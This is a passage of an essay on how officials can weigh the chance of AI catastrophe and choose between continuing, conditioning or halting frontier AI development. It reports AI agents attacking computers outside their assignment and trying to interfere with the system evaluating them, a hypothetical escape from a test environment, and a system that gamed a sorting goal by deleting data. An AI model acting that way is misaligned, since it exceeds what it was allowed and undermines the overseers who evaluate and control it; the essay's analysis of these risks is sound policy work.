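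The formula is correct whether or not the safeguards are independent, because each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards have already failed. The danger is that people will judge each safeguard separately and multiply the results. Suppose the problem of controlling AI is either easy or hard, with equal probability. If it is easy, each safeguard has a 90 percent chance of holding, and if it is hard, each has a 10 percent chance. Considered separately, every safeguard has a 50 percent chance, which seems to give 6.25 percent. But each failure is also evidence that the problem is hard:

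| Safeguard | Chance that it holds if all earlier ones have failed | Chance that it and all earlier ones fail |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 18% | 41% |
| Third | 11% | 36.5% |
| Fourth | 10% | 32.8% |

The true chance of doom is about 33 percent, more than five times the simple answer. There are good reasons to expect some dependence of this kind. Forecasters on the 2026 panel thought that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt, and this would weaken bans, alignment and oversight at once. Competition between companies could do the same. Such dependence would raise the strong optimist's estimate by the largest factor. If there is even a 1 percent chance that one cause defeats all four safeguards, the probability of doom is at least 1 percent, a hundred times her original figure.

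Dependence can also work in the other direction. A serious accident might persuade governments to ban dangerous research, so a failure in the oversight of a weaker system could make a ban more likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that saves a city in 2030. Because the disaster is averted, governments never impose the ban that would have saved humanity in 2040.

The answer also depends on how many safeguards the analyst lists. Four safeguards that each have a 50 percent chance of failing give a 6.25 percent chance of catastrophe, while eight give 0.4 percent. The equal-probability rule has a similar problem, because splitting one column into two changes the result. Cappelen and colleagues accept that other survival stories are possible, but doubt that adding them would justify strong optimism. Their model doesn't provide the justification that Narayanan and Kapoor want,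 because somebody still has to guess the inputs. It is useful for identifying which safeguard two people disagree about, and for checking whether someone's overall estimate fits her opinions about the individual safeguards.

### What tests and incidents measure

Some evidence about AI comes as frequencies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how often AI systems carry out attacks in simulations without being asked to. If a system attacks a computer outside its assignment in 200 of 1,000 runs on a simulated network, testers can be reasonably confident that it does this between about 17 and 23 percent of the time under those conditions.

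To turn this frequency into a probability of catastrophe, an analyst needs to know how closely the simulation resembles real use, including whether the testers switched off any safeguards. She also needs to estimate how often real users would put the system in such a position, what share of its attacks would succeed, whether anyone would stop it, and how likely the damage would be to spread from one network to the whole world. If the ranges for just three of these estimates each span a factor of ten, the range for the final probability spans at least a factor of 1,000, however many simulations the testers run.

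The frequency of attacks can still reveal a change between systems, such as when a new system attacks four times as often as an older one in the same test. A single attack is also enough to refute the claim that a system would never attack. In Betz's terms, it verifies a possibility, at least under the simulated conditions.

Real incidents are less artificial, but their rate is usually unknown. If companies report five break-ins by AI systems in a year, nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many times people ran such systems and how many break-ins went unnoticed or unreported. Nobody can extrapolate from small incidents to large ones as astronomers do with asteroids, because no physical law relates the frequency of password thefts, for example, to the frequency of wars.

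An official can learn more from incidents about how far to trust a safety argument. If an AI system escapes from a test environment that its developer had called isolated, the argument for isolation was wrong. Someone who counted such arguments and their failures could estimate how often they fail, much as Ord and colleagues used retractions to estimate how often scientific papers are seriously flawed.

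The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change faster than researchers can establish their risks. A government that acts early may adopt rules that turn out not to work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Waiting helps only if the evidence arrives in time. Researchers can find out early how often systems misbehave in tests, but they cannot get conclusive evidence about extinction in advance.

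### When a wide range is enough

Officials can sometimes use breakeven analysis to decide even when the range of estimates is wide. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, and the earlier precaution would halve the yearly chance of it for $10 billion a year. If each life is valued at $10 million, the precaution is worth its cost when the chance without it is above 1 in 400,000 a year.

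In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe by 2030 was 0.01 percent, or roughly 1 in 80,000 a year. The experts' median was 35 times higher. Both groups should therefore buy the precaution, and only someone whose estimate is much lower than the typical superforecaster's should refuse. The participants' choices support this. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among extinction risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI, even though they disagreed about the probability.

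Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a range proves nothing if both ends are guesses, and they would be right that it isn't a measurement. But an official who accepts the other numbers and still refuses the precaution is acting as if the chance were below 1 in 400,000 a year. She would find that figure as hard to justify to the public as 1 percent.

When the precaution is expensive, the range of estimates is no longer enough to decide whether to take it. If restrictions that halved the risk cost $4 trillion a year, they would break even at a probability of 0.1 percent a year. The experts' median estimate, averaged over the period to 2100, is about 0.16 percent a year and the superforecasters' is about 0.03 percent, so the restrictions would be worthwhile only on the experts' estimate. The two groups still disagreed after four months of discussion, and an official has little reason to expect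 another survey to resolve the disagreement.

A narrower range of estimates would not help the official if she doesn't know what the precaution would do. Experts in the MIT survey thought cost-effective measures would reduce the dangers, though five of the 24 risks would still have more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to make extinction more likely. If a restriction might either halve the risk or double it, a higher probability of catastrophe makes the decision more important but does not favor either choice. She would learn more from studying the restriction than from asking for another estimate of p(doom).

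## What the rival approaches recommend for advanced AI

An official deciding about advanced AI has more options than banning the technology or ignoring its dangers. Suppose she is considering three. She can let companies continue as they do now. She can let them continue on the strict condition that nobody trains or releases a more capable system until outside evaluators accept its safeguards. Or she can halt work on the most capable systems and leave existing ones in use.

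### Expected value and the cost of delay

The economist Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. The answer depends heavily on how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already comfortable. A simplified calculation in the spirit of his model shows why:

1. Set today's consumption at 1, and suppose that people value a year of life at six times a year's consumption.
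2. Suppose that AI either kills everyone, with probability p, or multiplies consumption by 20.
3. If the value of consumption rises with its logarithm, which corresponds to an η of 1 in Weitzman's model, a year of life is worth 6 now and 6 + ln 20, or about 9, with AI. The gamble is worth taking if 9(1 − p) is more than 6, which means that p must be below 33 percent.
4. If η is 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/C, where C is consumption. With AI it is worth 6.95, so p must be below 14 percent. Unlimited wealth would barely raise this figure, because a year can never be worth more than 7.
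5. If AI also doubled the number of years people had left, the good outcome would be worth twice as much.

| What AI brings if it goes well | Highest acceptable risk if η is 1 | Highest acceptable risk if η is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times today's consumption | 33% | 14% |
| 20 times today's consumption and twice as many years of life | 67% | 57% |

Jones likewise found that people who care less about extra wealth should accept much smaller risks, but that the prospect of longer lives can make large risks acceptable again.

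These limits are surprisingly high, partly because the calculation ignores future generations and assumes that people must either take AI now or never have it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has explored both assumptions. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that even a very long delay is worthwhile if it slightly lowers the risk of extinction. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he counted only people already alive, who will all eventually die unless medicine improves greatly. He found that they should often accept a high risk rather than wait long.

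By a rough calculation that counts only people now alive, delaying AI by a year is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually let half of them live much longer, a one-year delay would lead to 30 million deaths, compared with 8 billion in an extinction. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the total risk by 2100 at 0.38 percent, so on their estimate the delay would have to remove practically all of it. On the experts' estimate of 3 percent, it would have to remove about an eighth.

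Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still favors some delay, because he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time well. On the experts' estimate, that reduction could easily justify the delay.

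An indefinite halt is harder to justify this way because the losses it causes grow every year, and researchers may learn less from each additional year if they have only old systems to study. A halt could also be dangerous. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, warns that an overly cautious civilization might fail to develop a technology it needs to survive. But he adds that even tiny risks accumulate over long periods, and he doubts that anyone can calculate the expected utilities with much confidence.

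### Price's low bar

The philosopher Huw Price thinks people can recognize that a danger deserves attention without such a calculation. His rule in *Big Bang, Low Bar* is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The paper is partly a response to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on present harms. Price argues that the editors could not have had enough expertise to dismiss a warning from leading researchers with the certainty that such high stakes require.

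Price draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that institutions set their standards of evidence according to how harmful a mistake would be. Emergency rooms admit many healthy people with chest pains to avoid sending home someone who is having a heart attack. Criminal courts accept acquitting some guilty people to avoid convicting an innocent one. Wrongly dismissing the danger of AI could be far worse than wrongly worrying about it, so Price puts the burden of proof on people who want to dismiss it.

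He uses commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights, as a guide to how safe AI should be. He calls this rate a very crude upper bound on an acceptable risk to humanity. The bound is generous because an AI catastrophe could kill far more people than a plane crash. On a flight with 150 passengers, a 1 in 10 million chance of a crash that kills everyone on board means 0.000015 expected deaths. For a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people, the chance would have to be about 1 in 500 trillion to match that. It is also unclear whether a flight should be compared to a training run, a new product or a year of use.

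Price's rule is not strictly possibilistic, because it allows people to ignore a danger that is improbable enough. But nobody can currently show that the risk from AI is below 1 in 10 million, so in practice the rule requires people to take the danger seriously just because it is possible, without specifying what they should do next. Price himself makes a modest recommendation, that people who work on present harms and people who work on extinction should cooperate, since governments will have to regulate both.

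Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity goes further and seems to require a halt. But if Mandel is right that a halt could also end in extinction, the ban rules out every option. Hansson's test of alternative effects would then require judging which danger is more plausible. One of Mandel's examples is the Sun, which will expand and make the Earth uninhabitable in 5 or 6 billion years, leaving plenty of time for a pause of a few decades. A pandemic that only advanced AI could stop is a more urgent example, but anyone who uses it would have to explain why ordinary medicine and public health could not stop the pandemic.

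### One release at a time

Precaution can also give different answers depending on whether the official evaluates AI systems one at a time or as a series. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises this problem in a reply to Cappelen and colleagues, using a precautionary principle that forbids any policy with a high enough chance of very serious harm. The principle may allow a single new system because it adds very little risk and brings clear benefits, for instance in medicine, but forbid the whole series because the combined risk is too high.

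Suppose the limit is a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and each release has a 0.05 percent chance of causing one. An official who judges releases individually will approve 100 of them, although together they have a chance of

1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9 percent

If she judged the 100 releases as a single policy, she would forbid it. Vredenburgh argues that the principle does not determine whether she should judge them together or one at a time, and expects politicians to look only at the next decision, as they often have with climate change.

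The official could avoid this by setting a limit on the total risk and counting each release's risk against it. With these numbers, she would stop after about 20 releases. But she would need a risk estimate for each release, and a developer who wanted permission would have an incentive to argue for a low one.

Some harm may also build up even if no single system is dangerous. Vredenburgh borrows the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as nuclear war, and accumulative ones, such as a financial crisis. Banks may run down their reserves for years with no visible effect, because each can borrow from the others, until a shock hits many of them at once. Armies, companies and governments that all rely on AI could become fragile in a similar way.

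Testing each new system before release would miss this danger. A halt on the most capable systems would not remove it either, because organizations could keep installing existing systems everywhere. Vredenburgh suggests developing something like the stress tests central banks use to work out how a sudden shock would affect the financial system.

She also considers the hope that a serious accident will persuade governments to act. An official who left safety rules weak because they wanted such an accident would be using its victims as a means to help others. Without that intention, the strategy depends on luck, since the accident must be bad enough to change policy but not so bad that nobody can recover.

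### Whether insurers will cover AI

For Beck, a danger that private insurers refuse to cover is one that institutions can no longer manage in the usual way. Insurers have started to exclude some AI losses. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard liability policies. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims arising from "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion.

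The change has become easier to make since January 2026, when standard forms excluding generative AI, which produces text and images, came into effect. According to the National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, one form removes cover for injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation. But insurers don't have to use these forms, and many AI losses still fall under ordinary policies. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) gives as examples accidents involving self-driving cars and discrimination by hiring software.

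Some companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models for up to $50 million, but the largest AI developers want billions of dollars of cover. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

AI therefore passes the stricter version of Beck's test, which is whether anyone will sell a small policy. Insurers evidently know enough about ordinary AI errors to price them. They worry more about many claims arriving together. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. But a fault in a model that thousands of companies use could cause thousands of losses at once.

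The cases behind the exclusions also involve harms far smaller than human extinction. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI summary of search results falsely reported a lawsuit against it. An insurer's reluctance to cover such mistakes is no evidence about whether people will lose control of AI.

Beck's approach is more useful for setting strict conditions on AI than for deciding whether to halt it. A government could require developers to carry insurance, as it does with nuclear plants, and to pay into a common fund for larger losses. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect the systems. ABP Live's *Who Pays For AI Business Blunders?* describes a specialist insurer, Armilla, that tests AI models before covering them and may refuse some uses, such as medical diagnosis. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million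 has no financial reason to care how far losses exceed that amount.

For the larger dangers, Beck would want a political decision in which the people at risk have a say. Most of those people live outside the few countries that build the most capable systems, so his advice points toward international agreement. It does not settle whether governments should agree to set conditions on AI development or to halt it.

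### Rules triggered by what nobody can rule out

Ewald observed that people had begun to consult science for its doubts as well as its knowledge, and some AI companies have written this attitude into their rules. In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping people make weapons of mass destruction. The company had not established that the model was capable enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out.

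OpenAI took a similar step in August 2026. It said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the level of hacking ability it calls critical, and it paused internal work that did not meet stronger controls. In September it concluded that the model had reached that level and released it with restrictions on its most advanced hacking abilities.

An ordinary testing rule lets a company go ahead unless testers find a danger, while a "cannot rule out" rule requires precautions even if the testers find nothing conclusive. The second rule resembles Ewald's demon, but both companies took only limited measures against a suspected danger, as Godard recommends. If they had acted as if the worst were true, they would not have released the models.

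A safety case places a heavier burden on the developer. It is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to prepare safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers prepare them before training frontier systems. Amodei has made similar proposals for American law. He wants companies to assess the risks before each new training run and before they use a model internally, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

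A good reason to act that early is that a system can do damage before anyone releases it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computers outside their assignment and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them.

However, a safety case written before training has to rely on tests of earlier systems and on the strength of the barriers around the new one, because the new system does not exist yet. Ord and colleagues' objection that the argument may be flawed also applies. If 1 in 100 safety cases has a serious flaw, and a flawed one leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the risk from each training run is about 100 times Price's upper bound.

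Someone also has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. If "rule out" meant complete certainty, no company could train a new system, and strict conditions would amount to a halt. If the company itself decides, it can lower the standard when a competitor gets ahead. This is a reason for a regulator or an outside evaluator to decide instead. They would still have to choose a standard but would gain less from a lenient one.

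### What caution would cost

Two of Rawls's three conditions for maximin fit AI fairly well. People could hardly accept extinction, and nobody has a reliable probability for it. Sunstein writes that if aggressive measures against AI are justified, one reason is that the risks are potentially catastrophic and existing knowledge is not enough to assign probabilities to the worst cases.

He does not apply this reasoning to every use of AI. If a particular use would cost society $500 million and bring between $600 million and $500 billion in benefits, a ban would be a mistake whatever the probabilities are. Breakeven analysis cannot settle a case like the $900 million technology, where the possible harms are exceptionally serious and have no probabilities. It also does not help if the costs could range from nothing to extinction and the benefits from nothing to $2 trillion or more.

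The remaining condition is that the chooser cares little about what she gives up by being cautious. Sunstein doubts that this is true of AI. He writes that eliminating its worst cases would also lose "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, clearly thinks such gains matter.

But the condition concerns what people would lose under a particular precaution, and these losses differ greatly between the options. Strict conditions might delay some benefits by months or a few years, while an indefinite halt might mean losing most of them. Gardiner accepts large losses if society can manage them, so he could support strict conditions with some confidence. To support a halt, he would have to argue that people can manage without cures they might otherwise have had.

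Plain maximin ranks strict conditions and no conditions as equally bad, because the safeguards could fail and the worst outcome under either option is therefore extinction. It favors a halt if a halt is completely safe. If someone might secretly build a dangerous system during the halt, all three options have the same worst outcome and maximin ranks them equally.

The official can do better with Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which compares options by their lowest expected values. Suppose extinction scores −10,000, AI without extinction scores 100, and strict conditions reduce that 100 to 90 but halve the risk of extinction. The ranges below are invented for illustration.

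| Option | Score without extinction | Range for the chance of extinction | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0.1% to 5% | −405 |
| Strict conditions | 90 | 0.05% to 2.5% | −162 |
| Halt that everyone obeys | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Halt that some people secretly break | 0 | 0% to 3% | −300 |

She would choose a halt that everyone obeyed, but would prefer strict conditions to a halt that might drive the work into secret laboratories. Her choice therefore depends on the upper end of the range for a broken halt, and nobody has much evidence about that number. An optimist who looked only at the lower ends would let companies continue, because 100 is slightly better than 90 when the danger is almost zero.

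### Legal arguments for acting before proof

Some legal scholars think governments already have enough reason to regulate AI. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) responds to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that governments should not restrict AI on the basis of unreliable probabilities. He points out that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact figures. He adds that much of existing law would be invalid if governments could never restrict freedom because of a belief that reasonable people reject.

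Tokson recommends maximin for new technologies with a meaningful risk of catastrophe, and calls AI a prime example. He also thinks people can estimate the risk by dividing it into steps and finding precedents for each. For example, AI systems already outperform people at chess and other narrow tasks. Some have pursued goals their designers did not intend, including one that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it. And people have driven many less capable species to extinction.

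These two arguments don't fit together well, because the better the precedents are, the less reason there is to use a rule that ignores probability. If the precedents are poor, multiplying the estimates gives only the appearance of precision, and the steps may not be independent. Tokson also says that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10 percent or more, but in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, that was true under only some wordings of the question.

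His example of a suitable law was SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most capable models. The governor vetoed it later that month. Maximin gives little support to such a bill, because extinction would still have been possible under it. A better defense is that the requirements would have been cheap and might have lowered the risk. This is an expected-value argument with rough numbers.

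Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges governments to act. Compressed, their argument is:

1. AI may threaten human extinction, and there is no scientific agreement on how likely this is.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and under it governments may not use a lack of certainty as a reason to postpone measures against serious and irreversible harm.
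3. Under human rights law, governments must take positive steps to protect the right to life.
4. So governments must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI address discrimination, privacy and safety, but neither specifically addresses the risk of human extinction.

Lawyers who doubt the second premise can point to the many incompatible versions of the principle, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact legal content is in dispute. The first premise also requires more than a risk above zero, since almost anything meets that standard. Even if both premises hold, it follows only that governments must do something. A government that required safety cases could claim to have met its duty, and so could one that ordered a halt. The right to life might even count against a long halt if AI could have cured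 people who died during it.

### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should build resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever AI turns out to be capable of. Governments can require companies to report incidents, protect employees who expose dangers, fix weaknesses in important software and improve their defenses against pandemics. An official can support these measures without knowing whether an attack will come from an AI system, a criminal or a foreign army.

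They also argue that restrictions can make society more fragile. If the law lets only a few companies build capable systems, many people will depend on the same few models, and a single fault or theft could affect them all. Insurers fear this kind of concentration too. It is a serious drawback of strict licensing that the usual comparison of safety with economic growth leaves out.

Resilience avoids much of the dispute about probabilities because many of its measures are cheap and would be useful however likely a catastrophe is. It is the best response to the accumulative harms that Vredenburgh describes, and her stress tests would be one way to measure it. But nobody can recover from extinction, so someone who thinks an AI system could quickly disable human defenses will want to stop people from building it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that such a system is unlikely and that people will largely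 keep control of AI. Their case for relying on resilience therefore depends partly on a judgment about probability, even though they reject other people's estimates.

The two policies are partly compatible. A government can strengthen its hospitals and computer networks while requiring outside evaluation of new models. The policies conflict when a restriction keeps useful defensive tools from the public, or when a government puts so much effort into stopping the most capable systems that it neglects ordinary defenses.

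### The 2026 dispute over pacing

In September 2026, Amodei argued that companies had to slow the improvement of AI so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their own successors and because OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. He warned that within six to 12 months, more powerful agents might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

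He proposed three steps short of a halt: every leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian countries. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported the idea and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, also endorsed it, but expected companies to withhold new abilities from the public rather than slow their research. Withholding those abilities would not prevent accidents during training and testing.

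Amodei weighs a short delay in large benefits against the reduction in danger that the delay would bring. This is close to expected-value reasoning, though he doesn't calculate any expected values. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how people build and govern it, so it isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If he is right, a single figure for p(doom) would do little to help an official choose between policies.

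Good choices may not make the risk small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that careful work solves most problems with today's systems, but he does not think it will be enough for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He also objects that Anthropic's own race toward superintelligence encourages its competitors to race too. In *AI #197*, he adds that people lack a good plan even for a superintelligence that shares human goals, and that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one without such a plan. His objection supports a halt, but it is not possibilistic, because he thinks failure is likely and not just conceivable.

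President Donald Trump refused to slow development. Alberto Romero quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If the worst outcome is that a rival country wins, the precaution is to continue development, because slowing down risks that outcome. Amodei shares part of this fear. He insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he wants tighter limits on the sale of advanced chips. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described his proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

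All of them can therefore appeal to a worst case, so reasoning from the worst case alone cannot show who is right. Some of the disagreement is about facts that people can investigate. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Limiting the computing power that American companies use would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it.

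These estimates are rough and apply to a moderate slowdown. In a halt lasting many years, Chinese developers could catch up even without American models to learn from. But if the estimates are roughly right, strict conditions would set the United States back much less than Trump's argument suggests, and it could adopt some of them without waiting for China.

Anthropic tested its own proposal on a small scale that November by delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing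 flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is skeptical of Anthropic's announcement because nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough. The company had sold shares to the public 11 days earlier, and its prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. It had also kept releasing new products. The essay accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date, because a false statement to investors could have legal consequences.

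By the earlier calculation, about 3.5 million lives would be lost if a six-week delay postponed all of AI's benefits by six weeks. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least about 0.04 percentage points. Evaluators inside the company could check when training started and whether engineers had done the promised security work, but they would still have to judge whether that work had reduced the risk by even this small amount.
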